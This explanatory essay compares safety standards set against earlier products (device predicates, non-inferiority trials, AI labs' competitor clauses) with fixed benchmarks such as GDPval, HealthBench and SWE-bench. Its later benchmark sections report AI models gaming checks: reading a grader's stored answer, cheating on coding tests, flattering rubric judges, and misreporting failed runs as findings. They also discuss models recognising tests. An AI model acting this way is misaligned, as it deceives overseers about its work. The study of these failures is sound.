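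The choice of comparator also matters. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), mention a European transport principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Applied accurately and without a margin, that rule prevents safety from falling, whereas a rule that lets a manufacturer pick any product on the market does not, because the manufacturer could pick a less safe one.

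### Medical devices and their ancestors

Most moderate-risk medical devices enter the American market under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer names a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale, and shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. Both must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate may itself have been compared with an earlier device, and the chain can go back to devices sold before the law changed in May 1976, whose makers had never had to prove to the FDA that they were safe.

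Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one of these chains in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). The DePuy ASR XL hip had 95 ancestors over more than five decades, including early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed. DePuy didn't have to run a clinical trial before selling the ASR XL. It recalled the implant worldwide in 2010, after British records showed that surgeons had to replace about one in eight within five years. A limit on early replacements would have been an absolute standard, but applying it would have meant following patients for years.

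Carl Heneghan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017 for vaginal mesh implants. The clearances of 61 products traced back to two older products, from 1985 and 1996. The maker of the second had recalled it in 1999, but recalling a predicate doesn't automatically cancel the clearances that depend on it.

In 2011, a US Institute of Medicine committee concluded that 510(k) could not reliably test safety and effectiveness while it relied on equivalence to earlier devices, and recommended replacing it. The committee did not conclude that most cleared devices were unsafe. Many are small variations on products used for decades, and doctors would learn little from an expensive full trial of each one.

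The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, nearly all through 510(k). Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) examined the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended from a device without AI in the first generation. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates, so a program that detects a disease could descend from a device that did something else with the image. The researchers found few recalls that might have involved the AI itself, which is mildly reassuring, but a hospital may never notice that a program misses slightly more tumours than it should. Eric Wu and colleagues (2021) found that the makers of 126 of 130 AI devices had reported only retrospective studies, which use data already collected from patients.

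### Biocreep in drug trials

Drug researchers use *non-inferiority trials* to test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an established one, often because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. If each slightly worse drug became the comparator for the next, effectiveness could gradually decline, which is called *biocreep*, and after enough trials new drugs could be no better than a placebo.

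Long declines are unlikely in these trials because a drug passes only if its results make a shortfall as large as the margin implausible. Suppose a trial is large enough for an equally good drug to pass 90% of the time. By the usual test, a drug that is worse by the whole margin passes only 2.5% of the time, and one that is worse by half the margin passes 37% of the time. Ten drugs in a row, each worse by half the margin, would all pass about once in 22,000 attempts. The 18% fall in the opening example is therefore a limit on what the rule allows, and it is very unlikely under a strict test.

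Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated series of trials in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, varying the quality of the new drugs, the choice of comparator and the statistical method. Biocreep was rare except when the comparator's effect changed between trials. For example, an antibiotic might once have cured 80% of patients when a placebo cured 60%, but now cure only 66% because bacteria have become resistant. With a margin of 10 percentage points, a new drug that cures 58% is within the margin but worse than the placebo.

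Real trials also show little sign of a steady decline. Soonawala and colleagues (2010) pooled published non-inferiority trials and found that the new treatments were on average about as effective as the old ones. The true average could be lower, because some failed trials may not have been published. The main difference from the hip implants is that researchers had tested these drugs on patients, with a margin fixed in advance.

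### Marginal risk

Developers of advanced AI models make a similar comparison when they assess *marginal risk*:

marginal risk = total risk with the model − total risk without it

The second term depends on what else exists. A developer might compare a new model with the tools of some past year, with its own previous model, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, or with whatever its competitors have released. Williams and colleagues found that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of these referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly:

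| Company and date of framework | Role of the comparison |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Might lower safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust security if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
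| Meta, February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if a disaster would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither would count as critical under a literal reading of Meta's test. A terrorist who couldn't use one could cause the same disaster with the other, so neither model is necessary for it.

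OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses both a fixed baseline and a moving one. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological risk if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Because that baseline is fixed, the threshold doesn't move when other companies release dangerous models. But the safeguards OpenAI requires above the threshold can change. In its shorter public wording, OpenAI says that if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements".

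OpenAI sets four conditions for using this clause. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition limits how far standards can fall. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 on some scale and a careless rival's scored 50, OpenAI could go down to 51, and a third company with the same rule would stop there too. The careless company would set the level for the others, but the others wouldn't push one another lower.

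Companies that misjudge each other's safeguards can keep lowering their own in response. Williams and colleagues think competitors may underestimate a company's safeguards because some of them are secret. Suppose two companies follow the rule and each underestimates the other's safeguards by 5 points. The first estimates the second's score at 45 when it is really 50, and lowers its own to 46. The second then estimates the first's score at 41 and lowers its own to 42. Each believes it is the more careful one. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts is meant to prevent such errors, but the framework doesn't explain how OpenAI would inspect a rival's private safeguards.

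### The wording in 2026

OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, it had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Under its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

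In the 2025 clause in the table, Anthropic argued that lowering its safeguards would add only a small amount of risk if another developer had already gone ahead without them. It also promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February. *Time* reported that the company now promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Both promises depend on where competitors stand. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors".

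The new policy also requires regular Risk Reports. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these should be candid about absolute risk even when Anthropic's models add little to it. If Anthropic regularly publishes the level of absolute risk, readers can see whether it is rising, which they couldn't learn from a series of small marginal risks. GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

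Google DeepMind's clause in the table comes from version 3.0 of its framework, which also stated that its security recommendations would be of limited use to society unless the whole field adopted them. Version 3.1 replaced version 3.0 on 17 April 2026 and raised the security standard for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

### Reference models in the EU Code

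The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted under the leadership of Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and other experts, uses comparison more narrowly. Developers who sign the Code must normally have independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models. They may skip this step if they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to a reference model already shown to comply with the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The evidence includes comparable benchmark results and similar features, such as architecture. Developers are also exempt from publishing certain summaries for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

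*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer training three models called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar protections, it has little extra to do for them. This seems sensible when Sonnet and Haiku are smaller and less capable than Opus.

A developer usually has the information needed for a comparison only about its own models. It would therefore struggle to use a rival's closed model as the reference, so a careless rival can't easily lower the standard for everyone else. Security against theft is an exception, because Williams and colleagues read the Code as allowing comparisons with open models for that purpose. They find it less clear whether a developer may use competitors' models as the baseline for safety risks.

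The condition on the reference model prevents a chain of exemptions, each based on the one before, if only a full assessment can show that a model complies. Suppose model A has passed a full assessment and model B is exempt because it is similarly safe. Model C must then be compared with A or undergo its own assessment. If the permitted difference were 2%, no exempt model could be more than 2% worse than a fully assessed one. But if B's exemption also counted as showing compliance, C could rely on B and D on C, and ten steps would again allow safety to fall by 18%. Requiring a full assessment of the reference model suits the purpose of the condition much better.

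Even a sound reference model can become outdated. Model A may have passed before criminals discovered a new way around its safeguards, and model B would share the weakness. Similarly, the antibiotic no longer worked as well as in its original trial. Regulators would need to reassess the reference model when conditions change, and then check every model approved by comparison with it.

### If every developer makes the same argument

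Serious arguments support comparing a new model with those already available. If anyone can download a model that gives a certain kind of dangerous help, withholding an equally capable model may protect nobody. It also deprives honest users of a useful product, and the company that withholds it may lose business to the less careful one. Catastrophes are rare, so their absolute risk is hard to estimate, but evaluators can compare two models by running the same tests on both.

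Fixed thresholds can also be arbitrary. OpenAI's own framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while its legal framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Developers may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined that the model needed them.

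The argument that a second dangerous model adds no risk works best for deliberate misuse, but even there it holds only if criminals know about the first model and can easily switch to it. The two models must also be no more useful together than either is alone, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because models can have complementary strengths.

The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second one that does the same will harm more people. Risks of losing control of a model can also add up. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, and a second could double the probability. Ten such models with independent risks would raise it to 9.6%.

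Decisions that look reasonable for each company can also add up to a result that does not. Suppose the yearly risk of a disaster is 1%, and each of ten companies would add 0.1 percentage points by relaxing its safeguards. The first company raises the total risk by a tenth. By the time the tenth company decides, the total is 1.9%, so adding 0.1 points raises it by only about a twentieth. The total has then doubled to 2%, although each company's addition was smaller relative to the existing risk than the one before.

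Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that better protection at that mine alone would not have saved the worker. Some courts would hold all five owners liable anyway.

A company that refuses to reason this way may fall behind its competitors. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It later said that pausing work on its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI therefore proposed common capability thresholds, at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing. If governments or the companies themselves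 enforced such a rule, a careless competitor would no longer be a reason to lower the standard. The proposal does not yet specify where the first threshold should be or what evidence would suffice to pass it.

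## Fixed references: expert work, written criteria and checkable answers

Shared safety thresholds, like the ones OpenAI proposed, would require measuring every model against a fixed reference. Testers mostly use one of three: a person's finished work, a list of written criteria, or an answer that a program can check.

### Competing with an expert's work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses expert work as its fixed reference. The researchers collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, along with the work they had produced for each one. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. One asks for a stage plan for a five-member touring band. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour.

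The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. Because ties count in the model's favor, a model can score 50% without being quite as good as the expert. Suppose graders prefer the model's work on 40 of 100 tasks, prefer the expert's on 50, and call the other 10 ties. The model scores 50% although it lost more often than it won. If the two were equally good and tied on 10 tasks, the model would score 55%.

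The score also doesn't show whether the work was usable. If the expert did a poor job, the model can win with work that is only slightly better. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to rate the work with which GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the expert's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers things like a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost roughly 61% of its comparisons, so about 2% of all its work was catastrophic by this measure. The win rate counts each of those cases as one loss, the same as work that was only slightly weaker than the expert's. The experts' own work was not rated this way, so we can't tell whether 2% is worse than a person would do.

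OpenAI also used the win rate to estimate how much time a model could save. If an expert checks the model's attempt and redoes the task whenever it is not good enough, then

expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

An expert needed 404 minutes per task on average, and 109 minutes to check a model's attempt. If the expert checks the attempt first and redoes the task whenever the model loses, GPT-5's win rate of 39% brings the average total to about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. With GPT-4o's win rate of 12.5%, the total is 464 minutes, which is longer than doing the task alone. This calculation treats every losing attempt as unusable, although many of GPT-5's were acceptable, and it leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the expert misses.

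GDPval scores have risen quickly. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI did not include a GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) points out.

Scores may not be able to rise much above 85%. In the 2025 study, two experts agreed on a comparison 71% of the time. If each expert independently picks the truly better work with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 71% when q is about 82%. A model that did better work than the expert on every task would then win only about 82% of the time. This estimate is crude, because ties raise the score and graders probably agree more when one piece of work is much better. Patwardhan and colleagues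 say that GDPval has no upper limit, since they could replace the experts' work with a strong model's. That would separate the best models again, but the score would no longer show how they compare with people.

The testing company Artificial Analysis compares models with one another on the same tasks. In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with an Elo rating of 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so a rating of 1866 implies that Opus 5.5 would beat that model about 82% of the time. The rating doesn't measure how often Opus 5.5 would beat a professional.

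### What a doctor would look for

No expert's answer is needed when people can write down what a good answer must contain. HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. They wrote a separate rubric for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A language model reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score is

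score = points for all criteria met / highest possible number of points

Suppose a user writes that their father's face has started to droop on one side and his speech is slurred. A rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance at once | +10 | yes | no |
| Explains that these are signs of a stroke | +6 | yes | yes |
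| Tells the user to note when the symptoms began | +4 | no | yes |
| Recommends giving aspirin | −8 | yes | no |
| Score | | 8/20 = 40% | 10/20 = 50% |

Aspirin can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding, so answer A deserves its penalty. But answer B gets the higher score even though it never tells the user to call an ambulance. Doctors could prevent this by giving more points for that advice, or by failing any answer that leaves it out. Strengths can make up for a dangerous fault in a rubric score, just as they can in a vote. But a rubric, unlike a vote, records the fault, so anyone can count how many answers failed to mention an ambulance.

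The grading model also has to apply the criteria as a doctor would. Arora and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's grades with physicians' on a set of common criteria and found a macro-F1 of 0.71, where flipping a coin would give at most 0.5. Physicians also disagreed with one another, and GPT-4.1 scored higher than the average physician in five of the seven themes.

In 2025 the best model scored 60% on HealthBench, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* warns that these averages hide unreliable behaviour in emergencies and that worst-case scores were a third lower. On a newer test, HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, presumably because a longer answer can meet more criteria without being more useful to the patient. None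 of these percentages is a pass mark, and a score of 63.4% does not mean that 63.4% of the answers were safe.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can also provide the reward in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that a model's answer meets. Checking a mathematics answer against a key is the simplest case, a rubric with one criterion. The method makes reinforcement learning possible for questions that have many good answers. The paper reports HealthBench scores up to about 30% higher than when a judge gave each answer only an overall grade.

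The two kinds of reward also work together. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which using answer keys for closed questions and rubrics for open ones gave better results than using either alone. In mathematics, another study used rubrics to penalise false reasoning steps, which an answer key would not detect if the final answer was right.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports the best direct test of rubrics against comparisons. Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues wrote a checklist for each instruction, used it to grade pairs of answers, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs whose grades differed most. They compared this with training guided by existing reward models, and only the checklist method improved the model on all five tests. It added 4 and 6 points on two tests of following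 instructions, and 3 points to the win rate on ArenaHard.

Viswanathan and colleagues trained the model with DPO, which uses only the order of the two answers. An answer that met 40% of its checklist could still be the "chosen" one if the other met only 10%. The experiment therefore shows that written criteria can produce better preference pairs, but not that training on absolute grades beats training on comparisons. GRPO would also discard the absolute level of the rubric scores.

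Models also learn to satisfy the wording of a rubric. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Zenan Huang and colleagues (2025) found that their model began to open its answers by praising the user's question, or to describe its own answer as thorough and insightful. The judge rewarded this, so the researchers added a rubric to penalise it. A specific criterion such as "says that the drug must not be taken with alcohol" is harder to appear to meet without meeting it than "explains the risks clearly". But specific criteria take more work to write and still cover only the faults that somebody thought of.

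### When a program can check the answer

Tests and proofs depend least on a judge's opinion. OpenAI reports that an internal version of GPT-5.5 found a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before a certain pattern has to appear. Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, later verified the proof. Its result doesn't depend on a confident tone or another model's opinion. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the theorem they meant, and decide whether it is interesting.

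Rewarding a model for correct answers requires answers that can be checked, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes. Where such answers exist, this kind of reward is hard to outperform. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, for instance, training on checked answers gave the highest accuracy.

Software tests are less complete than proofs. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bug reports from twelve Python projects and runs tests on its repairs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter these projects, to review 296 AI-written repairs. The maintainers did not know who had written the repairs. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

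Many of the rejected repairs worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or did not fix the bug. The tests rarely rejected a valid repair. Among 27 issues where METR checked repairs that had failed the tests, it found this mistake in only one. Failing the tests is therefore strong evidence against a repair, much stronger than passing them is in its favor.

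METR's correction for inconsistent reviews shows how hard it is to find a firm standard for code. At METR's request, the maintainers reviewed 47 human repairs that their projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets a score of 50%. A score of 100% means that the maintainers accept a model's repairs as often as human repairs, so the score is again a comparison.

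The result doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and METR expects better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Newer benchmarks are designed to measure what METR found missing. FrontierCode, for example, grades whether a maintainer would accept the change, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on its main set.

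### How fixed tests go wrong

The most obvious weakness of a fixed test is that models approach the maximum score. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 35.4% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest problems in a revised version, so FrontierMath can hardly measure further progress.

Test questions also leak into training data, or resemble something already in it. Without its usual safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, so it built a version from vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so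 memorization may not explain the whole drop. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says SWE-bench Verified carries a similar risk because its bug fixes come from popular public projects.

A score can depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for a set of abstract puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. OpenAI's announcement featured the higher score. Both scores are correct, but only the lower one is comparable with a rival's score from the standard harness.

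Graders can change as well. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated checking programs, so the same work may get a different score. METR notes that maintainers may also change their standards as AI writes more of the code they review. Some tests are faulty from the start. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that of the eight benchmarks Epoch AI reviewed in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed and had too little information about four.

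Models may also get around the check instead of doing the task. In 2025, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program faster. The model searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the grading software had already worked out, and returned that instead of speeding up the program. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI led its launch of GPT-5.6 Sol with a record on a coding benchmark, while stating in its own safety documentation that the model sometimes cheats.

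*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, measures how often models game fixed tests by setting tasks that nobody can solve honestly. The researchers changed software tests so that they contradicted the instructions. A model could pass only by ignoring its instructions, so a high score was evidence of failure. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time in one version.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This ability makes good behaviour in a test less convincing, though it doesn't prove that a model behaves differently when tested.

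### Many tests on one scale

Testers usually respond to a ceiling by writing a harder test, but a score of 40% on the new test can't be compared directly with 95% on the old one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI, joins many tests into one scale. It gives each model an ability C, each test a difficulty D and a steepness s, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − D)))

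This is the Bradley-Terry curve with a test in place of the opponent. With a steepness of 0.1, two tests might give these results:

| Model's ability | Score on an easy test (difficulty 130) | Score on a hard test (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 170 | 98% | 73% |
| 190 | 99.8% | 95% |

The two strongest models score almost the same on the easy test but not on the hard one. If enough models have taken both tests, we can use their results to estimate how much harder the second is, and then place a model that took only one of them on the same scale. But once a model gets everything right on every test, the data put no upper limit on its ability, and somebody has to add a harder test that weaker models have also taken.

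Adding a constant to every C and D changes no prediction, as with Bradley-Terry ratings. Doubling every C and D while halving each s also changes no prediction. The scale therefore needs two fixed values, just as the Celsius scale used the freezing and boiling points of water. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses this method, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

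Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* scores Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra was 16 points above GPT-5, or four fifths of the distance between the two reference models. On software tests alone, Fable led by 167 to 164, so a single ability score doesn't show a difference that matters to a programmer. In October, Mantell and Stewart gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166. The estimate probably changed because Epoch AI keeps adding results to the index.

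These scores can show progress over several years, which an ordinary chatbot ranking can't do reliably. They don't show what a model with 166 points is good enough for. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for employees.

### Passing first, then ranking

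In an earlier round of the same office tests, which included designing graphics and planning experiments, even the best models' work was not good enough. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

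Some designs therefore apply a pass mark to each piece of work before ranking the models. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 professional tax assignments, and an attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on the rubric. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first, passing 10.8% of its attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6%. Even the top-ranked agent failed too often for a tax adviser to rely on it yet.

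Ranking agents by how often they pass can give a different order from ranking them by average score. Suppose agent A earns 90% of the points on every assignment, while agent B earns 96% on half of them and 60% on the rest. A has the higher average, 90% against 78%, but if the pass mark is between 90% and 96%, A never passes and B passes half the time. B is the better choice if someone checks each piece of work and can discard the bad ones. If nobody checks, A may do less damage.

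A threshold of 95% still allows an agent to miss the one criterion that matters most. Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of legal work, therefore gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric. Training methods can also put a requirement first, as Safe RLHF does by maximising helpfulness only within a limit on harm.

When a pass mark is so strict that nearly every attempt fails, the results give little evidence of which model is improving, and the gap between 10.8% and 9.6% on 50 assignments could easily be chance. The mark may also be as arbitrary as the driving-test score that Glass criticised. Testers can reduce both problems by publishing the full rubric scores next to the pass rates, so readers can apply a different threshold.

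Epoch AI has already dropped the task of making a basic chart from its office tests, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this task in its daily work. When several models can pass such a task, the staff can reasonably choose between them based on cost, speed or which charts they like best.
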